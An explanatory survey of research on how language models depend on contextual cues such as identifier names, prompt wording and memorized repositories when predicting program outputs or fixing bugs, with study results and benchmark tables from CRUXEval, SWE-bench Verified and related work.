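# How much language models depend on contextual hints when solving programming problems

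## What contextual hints are and how dependence on them is measured

Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, nearly always receive more than the bare task when given a programming problem. The input may include descriptive names, comments, the rest of a software project, or a remark about which method to use. A contextual cue (or hint) is anything in the input, beyond the bare task, that makes the right answer easier to reach. Cue dependence is the loss of success when a cue is removed or altered in a problem the model can otherwise solve. It matters because a model that scores well on neatly labelled problems may do worse on code with poor names or on a vague request.

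### Three kinds of cue

This short Python function counts the vowels in a word:

```python
def count_vowels(word):
    total = 0
    for letter in word:
        if letter in "aeiou":
            total += 1
    return total
```

Here is the same function without its descriptive names:

```python
def f(a):
    b = 0
    for c in a:
        if c in "aeiou":
            b += 1
    return b
```

Both versions return 2 for the word "planet". The names make the answer quicker to see, but they are a redundant cue, because the loop and the string "aeiou" determine the answer without them. If the function is renamed `count_consonants`, it still returns 2, though a reader who trusted the name would expect 4. That name is a misleading cue, because it points towards a wrong answer.

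Suppose instead that the task is to write the function, and the request reads "count the vowels in a word, and treat y as a vowel". For "yearly", a correct function returns 4. If the words about y were deleted, most programmers would write a function that returns 2. Those words are an informative cue because they state a requirement found nowhere else in the input.

Even a perfect programmer would fail after losing an informative cue, unless they asked or guessed right, so a model's failure there is not a sign of bad reasoning. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests for one task import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. When a model loses a redundant cue, the input still contains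 everything it needs. Failure then suggests that the model misread the program or traced it incorrectly, unless it was bad luck or the edit made the code harder to follow. Many of the field's methods are meant to rule out those last two explanations.

What kind of cue a name provides depends on the surrounding code. If a snippet calls a function from another file, the function's name may be the only evidence of what it does, which makes the name informative. For this reason Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), who study identifiers (the names programmers give to variables, functions and classes), change only locally defined names in their main experiments. Context also determines whether a reader can recover from a misleading cue. A careful reader of the vowel function can, because the loop contradicts the false name. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a task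 where the prompt gave an example with one leading space but the hidden tests required two. Nothing in the prompt contradicted the example, so a model that followed it failed the task.

### What "capable" can mean

Cue dependence presupposes a problem that the model can otherwise solve, and researchers have no single way of showing that it can.

To check whether a model has a capability, researchers usually look for another prompt, or one attempt among many, that succeeds. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model would need further training. But what a model counts as able to do also depends on how repeated attempts are scored. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran coding agents (models that can read files, run commands and edit code over many steps) ten times on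 each of 500 tasks. One open model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average single attempt. They estimate that it would solve 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five. *SWE Atlas* (2026) treats one success in three attempts as capability and three in three as reliability, while *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) requires a minimum probability of success, to exclude lucky guesses. Luck is a real concern, since 10.7% of passing runs in *AgentLens* (2026) reached a correct fix through a weak process.

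Success under a different prompt can also be hard to interpret, because that prompt may have supplied extra information. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, gave models programs that crash. With a standard prompt for an output value that did not mention errors, GPT-5.2 named the right error 15% of the time. Adding an instruction and an example about errors raised this to 81%. The model could therefore trace most of the crashes, but the new wording may simply have made clear that an error was an acceptable answer.

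A researcher can also ask the model directly about the key step. If the model overlooks that a list might be empty, for example, the researcher can ask what the code does with an empty list. A right answer shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that it would have noticed the need for it, because the question itself points to the fact that matters. A wrong answer is also hard to interpret, because a question about one step is not always easier than the whole problem. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), the strongest setting, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning, predicted the final output of longer runs in 77.0% of cases, but the values of selected variables partway through in only 65.5%. The questions about variables also required a structured answer, which may account for some of the gap.

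The remaining kind of evidence is that the model wrote both the problem and a solution that passed a check. This is not decisive, because an author can work backwards from an answer. For example, anyone can multiply two large primes and ask for the factors, then be unable to find them later without notes. The model may also have reproduced a problem from its training data, and the check may have been too weak to catch a wrong solution.

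### Two common test formats

In output prediction, a model reads a program and an input and must state the output without running the code. *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) popularized the format with 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines each. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, got 81% of the outputs right. The format suits the study of contextual hints because a self-contained program and its input fully determine the answer. The model therefore doesn't need names or comments to work it out, and a computer can grade the reply. However, the format tests reading code, while most people use models to write it.

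Repository tasks are closer to that work. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the *SWE-bench* tasks from public Python projects on GitHub. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) and kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request) and came with tests. They also required at least one test to fail before the change and pass after it, which left 2,294 tasks. The model receives the text of the issue and the project as it stood before the change, and must edit the code without seeing the tests. The resolution rate is the share of tasks for which the model's edit passes all the tests. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96%. By February 2026 the best result on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks screened by human reviewers, was 80.9%.

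Sorting cues into redundant and informative takes judgement here because the tests may enforce details that neither the issue nor the code reveals. To address this, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) adds a written list of requirements and a description of the interface to each task, but OpenAI later audited the benchmark and still judged about 30% of its tasks broken. A project's later history can also provide unintended cues because it contains the human fix, so the research organisation Epoch AI deletes everything after the date of the issue before it runs *SWE-bench Verified*.

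### The paired test and its arithmetic

The basic score in both formats is pass@1, the share of problems solved in a single attempt. When a model attempts each problem several times, researchers estimate pass@1 by averaging the success rates. To measure the effect of a cue, they give the model the same problems twice, changing only the cue, and compare the results problem by problem. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this question-level comparison for evaluations in general. It is much more sensitive than comparing scores from two different sets of problems, since one set may happen to be easier. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates the gap needed for statistical significance on a popular set of 164 programming problems, for a model that solves half of them. The gap is about 11 percentage points for an unpaired comparison, 8 with pairing, and between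 2 and 4 with pairing and averaging over many attempts.

In an invented example, a model solves 80 of 100 problems with a cue present and 68 after the experimenter removes the cue. Without the cue, it fails 17 problems that it had solved before and solves 5 that it had failed. The 17 lost problems are 21% of the original 80, but they did not necessarily all depend on the cue.

But models give different answers on different runs, so the experimenter also repeats the first condition, with the cue still in place. Suppose the model now fails 9 of the 80 problems it solved the first time but solves 9 others, so its score stays at 80.

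| Second run (invented figures) | Lost, of the 80 solved at first | Gained, of the 20 failed at first | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cue still present | 9 | 9 | 80 |
| Cue removed | 17 | 5 | 68 |

About 9 of the 17 losses would have happened anyway, because the 80 included some lucky successes that would not reliably repeat. The cue therefore accounts for only about 8 losses, which is 10% of the 80 and less than half the first estimate.

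The score nevertheless fell by 12 points. The other 4 points come from fewer gains, since the model newly solved 5 problems without the cue but 9 in a plain repeat. Let *p* be the chance of solving a problem with the cue and *q* the chance without it. The chance of solving a problem and then failing it is *p*(1 − *q*) if the cue is removed and *p*(1 − *p*) if it stays. The difference is *p*(*p* − *q*), which is zero if the cue has no effect. The shortfall in gains is (1 − *p*)(*p* − *q*), and adding the two differences gives *p* − *q*, the full drop in the chance of success.

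The direction of the changes matters more than their number. In the invented figures, 22 results changed when the cue was removed and 18 changed when nothing was, which looks like almost no effect. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) explain why a real effect can look this small in *Instability Floors*, a study of medical agents whose mathematics applies to any yes-or-no result. The expected rate of changes between two conditions equals the rate on identical reruns, averaged over the two conditions, plus the square of the shift in the probability of success. A shift of 0.1 therefore adds only 0.01. They recommend a signed test, which checks whether the changes are mostly in one direction. If the cue had no effect, each of the 22 changes would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, and a split at least as uneven as 17 to 5 would occur less than 2% of the time.

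Real reruns vary about this much. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 web-development tasks (11.5%) switched between pass and fail across two runs that were identical up to the point of scoring, even though the model ran at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent, and note that most researchers run each task once. A cue effect of two or three points from a single run could easily be noise.

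### Floors, ceilings and controls

A paired test can also miss a real effect. If the model fails every problem even with the cue, removing the cue cannot lower the score. This is called a floor effect. It occurred in the October 2026 study of real programs with a routine from NetworkX, a Python library for graphs, where the best of seven model settings answered 6 of 120 questions and the other six answered none. A ceiling effect occurs when the problems are so easy that the model doesn't need the cue. This hid a difference between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which both scored 99.24% on the original CRUXEval programs. When Spiess and colleagues rewrote the code without changing its behaviour, for instance by turning one type of loop into another, GPT-5.2 fell to 76% and Gemini 3 Pro only to 96%.

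Problems of medium difficulty are the informative ones, but they differ between systems. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested two agents, Claude Code and Codex, on 15 tasks and found that 6 were borderline for exactly one of them. A set chosen to suit one agent may therefore be useless for another. Khatri also calculates that such a design would need roughly 120 to 200 tasks to reliably detect a 10-point effect.

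One of the two most important controls is to use held-out tasks, created after the model's release so that it cannot have seen them in training. Jimenez and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that new issues could keep supplying tasks later than a model's training data. Without this control, memory can hide a model's dependence on hints. The tests for one SWE-bench Verified task require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the problem statement does not explicitly ask for, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from the project's published history. If the prompt had mentioned the parameter, deleting that mention might not have affected the model's performance. Memory can also create apparent dependence, if a familiar name prompts the model to recall a memorized solution and the model fails once the name is removed.

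The other control checks whether the change itself made the task harder. One way to do this is to make a second edit of similar size that leaves the cue alone. Shen and colleagues did this in an experiment that required adding lines of code. For comparison, they added a similar block of lines that had no effect and kept all the names. The added lines alone reduced GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy at matching code to descriptions from 78% to 64%, while three other models each lost less than one point. Without that comparison, GPT-3.5-turbo's trouble with the extra lines would have looked like dependence on names. Sometimes no clean control is available. In the October 2026 study, *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, switching to an input that made the same program run longer turned 528 right answers into wrong ones and 147 wrong answers into right ones across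 2,397 pairs, a net drop of 16 points. The study does not attribute the drop to length, because the new inputs could also change the path through the code, the values involved and the form of the answer.

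## Reading code whose names have been removed or made misleading

Names are a convenient cue to experiment on because a tool can replace all of them without changing what the program does. If a model's score then drops, there are fewer possible causes than if the code itself had changed.

### How consistent renaming works

This function adds up the hours by which each shift exceeds a limit:

```python
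def overtime(shifts, limit):
    total = 0
    for hours in shifts:
        if hours > limit:
            total += hours - limit
    return total
```

With shifts of 7, 10 and 9 hours and a limit of 8, it returns 3, the sum of 0 hours for the first shift, 2 for the second and 1 for the third.

To rename the function consistently, a tool first lists the names that the function defines for itself, which here are `overtime`, `shifts`, `limit`, `total` and `hours`. It picks a new name for each, avoiding any that the program already uses, and replaces every occurrence, including calls to the function from elsewhere. Words that belong to Python, such as `for` and `return`, stay as they are. With placeholders, the result is:

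```python
def func0(var0, var1):
    var2 = 0
    for var3 in var0:
        if var3 > var1:
            var2 += var3 - var1
    return var2
```

Python uses a name only to find the value attached to it, so the choice of name doesn't affect the calculation. For the same shifts, `var2` starts at 0, rises to 2 and then to 3, just as `total` did. False names make no difference either:

```python
def count_long_shifts(shifts, limit):
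    count = 0
    for shift in shifts:
        if shift > limit:
            count += shift - limit
    return count
```

The function still returns 3, but a reader who trusted its name would answer 2, because two of the three shifts are longer than 8 hours.

Researchers call an edit like this a semantics-preserving change, and it is easy to get wrong. If `total` and `hours` both became `x`, the loop would overwrite the running total and the function would return 10. Renaming can also break programs that look up a name as text while they run. Shen and colleagues leave such cases out and check that each program's structure is identical apart from the names. Spiess and colleagues run every renamed program and compare its output with the original's.

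Renaming does remove some information, however. A reader of the placeholder version can work out that the function adds up amounts over a threshold, but not that the amounts are hours of work. The names are therefore redundant for predicting the output, but partly informative for explaining what the code is for.

### Summaries and predicted outputs

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, tested GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder 480B and DeepSeek V3 on both kinds of task. They renamed identifiers in four ways. One used numbered placeholders, and another used long strings of near-identical characters. A third borrowed terms from an unrelated field, such as the names of hormones. The last used names that imply the wrong behaviour, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds.

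In the first task, each model summarized code and GPT-4o graded the summaries out of 100. The code came from ClassEval, a set of Python classes (bundles of related functions) with descriptive names, and LiveCodeBench, which contains solutions to programming-contest problems.

| Model | ClassEval, original names | ClassEval, renamed | LiveCodeBench, original names | LiveCodeBench, renamed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
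| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 78.4 |

Renaming removed less information from the contest code. Its variable names have a median length of about two characters, against about eight in ClassEval, and the algorithm usually reveals what the program is for. Models gave similar descriptions of a function that turns a string into a palindrome, with or without its names. In ClassEval, however, GPT-4o recognized one class as a Minesweeper game when it had its original names, but after renaming described line by line how the code updated a grid. The rules of the game were still in the code, so a careful reader could have recognized it. In other classes, the names may have been the only evidence of the purpose. The summary scores combine these two situations,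 so they overstate how much the models misread.

Output prediction avoids this problem because the names are redundant, but accuracy still fell. In a preliminary experiment, for which Le and colleagues don't name a model, it fell from 85.7% to 76.1% on ClassEval and from 85.4% to 71.2% on LiveCodeBench. They then tested the four models separately on 37 classes and 96 contest solutions, all with complicated branching, and ran each test five times.

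The detailed results do not fit the idea that the models were relying on what the names meant. On average across the four models and both sets of programs, misleading names lowered scores by only 3.6 percentage points, the least of the four schemes. Placeholders lowered them by 5.3 points, terms from another field by 5.6, and strings of near-identical characters by 11.7. Those strings also make variables hard to tell apart, so the drop from plain placeholders is a better estimate of how much missing names affected these models, though it ranged from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 15.

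Le and colleagues suspected that familiar names prompted the models to recall stored answers. To check, they gave the programs new inputs that lead to different outputs, and counted how often a model still gave the old output. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did so for 13 programs with the original names, 5 with the lookalike strings and 2 with misleading names. For Llama 4 Maverick, the counts were 9, 5 and 3. These two models therefore recalled some answers, and the original names helped to trigger that recall. DeepSeek V3 never repeated an old LiveCodeBench answer, yet lost 7.5 points there with the lookalike strings, so recall is unlikely to explain its loss.

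### Whether false names pull answers towards them

A false name might simply confuse a model, or it might lead the model to a particular wrong answer. Shen and colleagues built Face/Off, a set of renaming experiments released in September 2026, partly to distinguish these two effects. As well as using placeholders, they gave each program names from an unrelated "donor" program.

In one task, the model saw a piece of code and a description and had to decide whether they matched. Llama 3 70B accepted 88% of the true descriptions with the original names. With placeholders, it accepted 75%, though it still rejected every false one. In a second version, the model saw the true description next to the donor program's description and had to choose between them. Llama 3 was right 98.6% of the time, both with the original names and with placeholders. It could still tell which description fitted the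 code better, so the missing names had mainly made it more reluctant to accept a description on its own.

Donor names had a much larger effect. In the same choice test, accuracy fell to 73% for Llama 3, from 99% to 76% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 99% to 79% for DeepSeek-Coder-V2. GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 93% to 52%, about the same as guessing. Placeholders had barely lowered the scores of GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, so the drop came from donor names making the wrong description look right, not from renaming itself.

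The results were similar when the models had to finish a half-written function. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 completed 86% of the functions correctly with the original names, 89% with placeholders and 57% with donor names. In one example, GPT-3.5-turbo received the first half of a function meant to compute the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of a set of numbers from their mean. That half already calculated the mean, and with placeholders the model completed the function correctly. When the donor names included `even_odd_count`, it wrote code that counted the even and odd numbers and returned the difference. The wording of summaries also moved towards the donor program's description, but stayed closer to the true one.

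The function's name seems to matter most. Replacing it lowered summary scores more than replacing a parameter or a variable inside the function, even though the name appeared only 1.1 times per program on average.

Shen and colleagues then tried to remove the effect in two ways. They gave the models worked examples with altered names. Separately, they told the models that names might have changed and asked them to swap in placeholders before answering. Both methods helped somewhat, but summaries of misnamed code stayed worse than summaries of the original code. They also trained smaller models on code with placeholders. For CodeT5, this raised the summary score under donor names from 11.7 to 15.0 but lowered it under the original names from 22.6 to 20.9. The score measures overlap with the wording of a human summary, so a correct description that uses different words can score low.

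In their last experiment, the model had to state the type of one variable, such as a list or a number, when nearby code was enough to determine it without the name. Across 317 variables, changing the name moved accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 points, and none of these differences from the original was statistically significant. GPT-4o-mini even did better with a misleading name than with a placeholder. The test was easy, however, because many of the types were simple and only one name changed, so the surrounding names could still help.

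The four main models in Face/Off all date from 2024, and none reasons at length before answering unless the prompt asks for it. It is well established that false names mislead such models, but Face/Off cannot show how strong the effect is in newer ones.

### Why GPT-5.2 lost 23 points and Gemini 3 Pro lost one

Spiess and colleagues tested more recent models on CRUXEval programs, replacing the names in them with common names from 50 popular Python projects. The new names were ordinary words but had nothing to do with the programs. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.24% to 75.75%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell only from 99.24% to 98.37%.

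Taken alone, this suggests that GPT-5.2 depends heavily on names, but Spiess and colleagues also ran tests that left the names unchanged. In one, they gave each program ten new inputs. In another, they changed only the instructions, asking the model to pay attention to types and to name the error if the code would crash, though none of the programs in that comparison crashed.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 Nano |
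| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 99.2% | 99.2% | 97.2% |
| Only the names | 75.8% | 98.4% | 93.9% |
| Only the inputs | 79.6% | 99.4% | 96.6% |
| Only the instructions | 76.2% | 99.4% | 97.1% |

(The last two rows cover 684 of the programs, on which GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 99.1% with nothing changed, and GPT-5 Nano 96.8%.)

GPT-5.2 reached 99% accuracy only when the program, the input and the instructions were all in their published form. Changing any of these lowered its accuracy to between 76% and 80%, so the loss is not specific to names. Once the instructions had changed, new inputs made almost no further difference, with accuracy at 76.2% on the old inputs and 76.0% on the new ones.

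Memorized answers would produce this pattern. CRUXEval was published in 2024, and OpenAI's reference page for the model, *GPT-5.2*, gives a knowledge cutoff of 31 August 2025, so the benchmark's programs, inputs and answers could all have been in the training data. The new instructions might also have caused errors by making the model more likely to predict crashes, but Spiess and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 wrongly predicted an error in only about 4% of the cases it had previously got right.

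Memory explains the 99%, but not why the score without it was as low as 76% when Gemini 3 Pro stayed above 98%. The models' default settings could explain the difference. Spiess and colleagues kept these settings because developers often do. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* gives the default reasoning effort as "none", which means the model produces no hidden reasoning before it answers. The guide recommends asking the model to outline its steps in that case, but the CRUXEval instructions forbid any extra output. Gemini 3 Pro's thinking level defaults to high, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*. GPT-5.2 therefore had to answer immediately, while Gemini 3 Pro could work through the program first.

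This may also explain why GPT-5 Nano, a smaller and older model, beat GPT-5.2 by 17 points on the new inputs. Spiess and colleagues suggest that compressing the model made it more robust. A simpler possibility is that GPT-5 Nano reasoned before answering and GPT-5.2 did not.

That leaves reliance on names as a third explanation. Names can act as a shortcut. *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a program that counts the ways to choose 2 items from 3. When the function was called `binomialCoefficient`, the model recognized it and answered from the mathematical formula. When the names were replaced and useless code was added, the model went through the program statement by statement. It got the right answer, 3, both times. But CRUXEval calls every function `f`, so the name that usually reveals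 the most was missing from the start, and GPT-5.2 had little meaning to lose.

The most likely explanation is that GPT-5.2 could work out roughly three quarters of these outputs without reasoning, and recalled most of the rest. Running it on the renamed programs with reasoning switched on would test this directly, but Spiess and colleagues used only the default setting. Their result is weak evidence that GPT-5.2 depends on names, and better evidence that a model can score almost perfectly on a public benchmark when its ability is much lower.

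### Agents that can run the code

Reading code without running it is an unusual restriction. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents that could also run shell commands and Python scripts. The agents attempted capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to recover a secret piece of text, for example by reversing an encryption program or getting past a password check. The study covered 16 challenges and 9 models released between June and December 2025, with some of the models tested at two reasoning settings.

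The agents solved 98.0% of the original challenges and 97.3% of the versions with randomized names. Each figure comes from 1,040 attempts, and the difference is within the margin of error. The agents also did not have to work harder without the original names, since their total tool commands rose only from 4,440 to 4,535.

However, a success rate of 98% is close to the maximum. Honarvar and colleagues chose challenges that earlier models could solve reliably, and three of the 16 required little more than running the program provided. On harder versions, the names seemed to matter. When they inserted useless loops into the code, agents solved 88.5% of the challenges with the original names and 81.2% with random ones. With a mixture of useless loops, conditions, functions and comments, the figures were 64.0% and 55.7%. The original names may have made it easier to tell the real code from the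 padding.

Switching to high reasoning made little difference to the agents, although it may have mattered a great deal in the CRUXEval comparison. An agent can write a short script to calculate a value, so it has less need to work the value out internally. When the code became harder to read, agents mostly failed by running out of their token budget (the limit on how much text the model could process). This accounted for 97.9% of failures, while wrong answers accounted for only 1.1%.

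### How human readers cope

Programmers also use names as a guide, so we should expect language models to be somewhat sensitive to them. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared small language models with 50 computer science undergraduates from an earlier experiment. Both groups predicted the output of short Python and JavaScript functions.

| Reader | Original names | Uninformative names | Misleading names |
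| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% |
| Beginners | 34.2% | 26.7% | 26.3% |
| Most experienced students | 40.5% | 44.0% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |

The two strongest models lost nothing, or almost nothing, when the names were uninformative, but more than 10 points when they were misleading. Beginning students lost about 8 points in both cases. The most experienced students did better with misleading names than with the original ones, which none of the models did. These students may have noticed that the names were wrong and traced the code more carefully. But the improvement could be due to chance, because there were only 50 students, divided into three levels of experience.

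Misleading names did not consistently make the models more confident in their wrong answers. In a separate set of 50 tasks, the models' average confidence in wrong answers was higher with misleading names than with uninformative ones on 24 tasks and lower on 26. The models in this study were far smaller than those people normally use for programming, and several scored close to zero on the original code, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a leading model would fare against an experienced programmer.

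### False names that survive a clean-up

A model can understand code correctly and still repeat its false names. Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, tested this mainly on Claude Opus 4.6, in March and April 2026. The task was deobfuscation, turning deliberately scrambled code back into something readable. One program drew a diagram in which points push each other apart. Before scrambling it, Guzmán Lorenzo changed the name of the repelling force to `attraction` and the name of the damping, which slows the points, to `amplification`.

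False names appeared in the cleaned-up code in all eight basic runs. Yet Claude had usually understood what the code did. In 15 of the 17 runs that Guzmán Lorenzo checked for this, it wrote a correct comment beside a wrong name, such as a note about repulsion strength next to a variable called `attraction`. Across 12 runs, some prompts told Claude to verify that each name matched the mathematics, and one warned that the names might be deliberately false, but the false names remained every time.

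Guzmán Lorenzo got much better results by asking for a fresh implementation instead of a clean-up. `attraction` then appeared in one run out of five and `amplification` in none. With a second program, which finds a route through a grid, the false names remained in all five clean-ups but appeared in none of the five fresh versions. Claude also corrected false names in code that had never been scrambled, although each of those tests was run only once.

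Keeping the false names may have been a reasonable reading of the request, since someone who asks for scrambled code to be restored may want its original names, even bad ones. This would explain why the model kept the names and put the correct meaning in the comments. It explains less well why the names remained after an explicit instruction to check them. In either case, the next reader of the code will still see the false names. When a new session of Claude had to check the cleaned-up code, it noticed the mismatch but did not fully correct the names in any of three runs. The evidence comes from two programs and one main model, and the same person designed the tests and judged the comments.

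### When names matter

The clearest pattern is that models need names more to recover what code is for than to work out what it does. Purpose is often recorded only in the names, so summaries of descriptively named code get worse without them. Translating a program into another language requires only that it behave the same. Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, scrambled programs by five methods, two of which were forms of renaming, and asked seven models to translate them into Python. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 92.9% of the original programs and 90.0% of the scrambled ones. Qwen3-Coder-30B went from 88.3% to 90.5%. The much weaker CodeLlama-7B fell from 57.1% to 48.9%.

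Wen and colleagues also had each model tidy up the scrambled code before translating it. This lowered the success rate of GPT-4.1, a capable model, from 90.0% to 86.8%. The extra step fixed 70% of the translations that scrambling had broken, but it broke 8% of the far larger number that scrambling had left correct.

When a model traces what a program does, being able to work through the steps seems to matter more than the names. Gemini 3 Pro, which reasons by default, lost less than one point on renamed programs. An agent can also run the code, which shows what a function returns regardless of its name. But running the code doesn't reveal what the function is for, and it helps only if the agent thinks to do it. Agents also use names to find the right file in a large project, so renaming a whole repository is a harder test than renaming a single program.

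Misleading names usually do more harm than meaningless ones when a model is asked what code is for, as the test with two descriptions to choose between showed. The evidence is mixed when the task is to predict outputs. Misleading names lowered the two small reasoning models' scores by more than 10 points, but in *When Names Disappear* they did less harm than placeholders. None of these experiments included a model released since mid-2026. The newest was Claude Opus 4.6, whose results suggest that a model may repeat a false name even when it understands what the code does.

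## Familiar repositories as a cue to memory

Django, a Python framework for building websites, has a class called `QuerySet`. Any programmer could guess from the name that it involves database queries. Someone who works on Django would also know which file defines it, and might remember how the maintainers fixed a particular bug in it. A language model can use the name in all three ways, because its training data probably includes Django's code, bug reports and fixes. File paths, project names and the wording of an issue can also trigger recall.

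In unfamiliar code, such as a company's private project, a model can still use descriptive names to work out what the code does, but it has no old fix to recall. High scores on well-known projects may therefore be a poor guide to how a coding agent will do elsewhere.

### Recalling fixes without seeing the code

Models can sometimes recall a fix from very small hints. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that Gemini 3 Flash, given only the ID of a SWE-bench Verified task, described the bug (a username check that allowed a line break at the end) and reproduced the corrected line. Claude Opus 4.5, given a task's ID and a short description, quoted a comment from the affected code word for word. GPT-5.2, given an ID and part of one sentence from the issue, recalled the condition that the maintainers had added to Django's login code, but put it a few lines too early, where it would have rejected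 some valid logins. These examples don't measure how often such recall happens. OpenAI found them by having GPT-5, which had access to the answers, try different prompts over 15 rounds per task.

Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, ran a simpler test on a larger scale. They gave ten models the name of a project and the text of an issue, and asked which file contained the bug. The models could not see the code or a list of files. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 76% on SWE-bench Verified. The averages for all ten models were:

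| Source of the issues | All issues | Issues without a file path or import statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 67% | 59% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 64% | 57% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 50% | 39% |
| Other popular projects | 50% | 37% |

The 50% on other projects suggests that a model can often work out the file from the issue and some general knowledge of the project. The extra 17 points on SWE-bench Verified are hard to explain without memory of the tasks themselves. Reviewers chose the Verified tasks partly for their clarity, but this cannot explain much of the gap, because the models did nearly as well on SWE-bench tasks outside that selection. The results give little support to Liang and colleagues' further claim that models have a general advantage on the SWE-bench projects, since the models did no better on newer issues from those projects than on issues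 from other popular ones.

The same pattern appeared when the models had to write code. Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that a fix had changed and asked the models to write them again. On Verified tasks, 35% of the five-token sequences Claude 4 Opus wrote matched the real fix, compared with 18% on newer issues from the same projects.

Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, found a larger gap with a stricter test. From the issue text alone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed every file that the fix changed in 65% of Verified tasks, but in only 12% of tasks from BeetleBox, another collection of bugs from popular projects. Part of that gap probably comes from the number of files to find rather than from memory, since most Verified fixes change only one file and one correct guess is usually enough. When the model had to find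 at least one of the right files, it succeeded in 73% of Verified tasks and 43% of BeetleBox tasks.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) tested recall in more detail. Human experts divided each issue into small pieces of information and revealed them to a model round by round, from general to specific. The model also saw the task's ID, but none of the code. After each round, the experts checked whether its answer included task details they had not yet revealed. Every model tested showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of Verified tasks and recalled part of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18%.

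The 18% figure is stronger evidence than the 65% figure, which seems to include tasks where the model named only an affected file or function. Models can often do that for issues outside SWE-bench too. Running the same test on new tasks would have shown how many of those answers were good guesses, but Chen and colleagues report no such comparison.

### How SchrodingerRepo disguises a project

A model may remember a fix without needing that memory to solve the task. To test whether models need it, Chen and colleagues built SchrodingerRepo, which disguises the projects in SWE-bench Verified without changing what the code does. It makes four kinds of change, which they call levels.

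Level 1 rewords the issue. One language model rewrites it, another checks that every requirement is still there, and an engineer reviews the result.

Level 2 changes names throughout the project, including those of files, folders, classes and functions. A program splits each name into words and replaces each word. `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, and `Query` also becomes `Ledger` in other names. The program keeps the capitalization style and leaves names from outside libraries alone.

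Level 3 shuffles the functions and classes within a file, except where Python requires one to come before another. Level 4 rewrites code near the bug without changing its behavior. To save computation, Chen and colleagues applied these two levels only to the files or passages that the human fix changed. They kept a new version only if the tests for the bug still failed and every test that had passed before still passed.

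In level 2, the agent sees new names, but the files on disk keep their original ones. A program translates everything that passes between the agent and the files. If the agent searches for `LedgerSuite`, the program searches for `QuerySet` and puts the new names into the results before showing them. It also changes the new names in the agent's edits back to the originals. At the end, SchrodingerRepo compares each file with its original version and submits the differences as the patch, so the standard SWE-bench tests can check it.

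### What the disguise cost

Chen and colleagues tested each task in three random disguises and averaged the results. The table gives pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified for the three models that attempted all 500 tasks.

| Version of the task | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Reworded issue (level 1) | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% |
| New names (level 2) | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% |
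| New order (level 3) | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% |
| Rewritten code (level 4) | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% |
| All four levels | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% |

A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, and its score fell from 56.7% to 42.3%. The full disguise lowered scores by 6.0 to 14.4 points, but the largest drop was on tasks chosen because models seemed to have memorized them.

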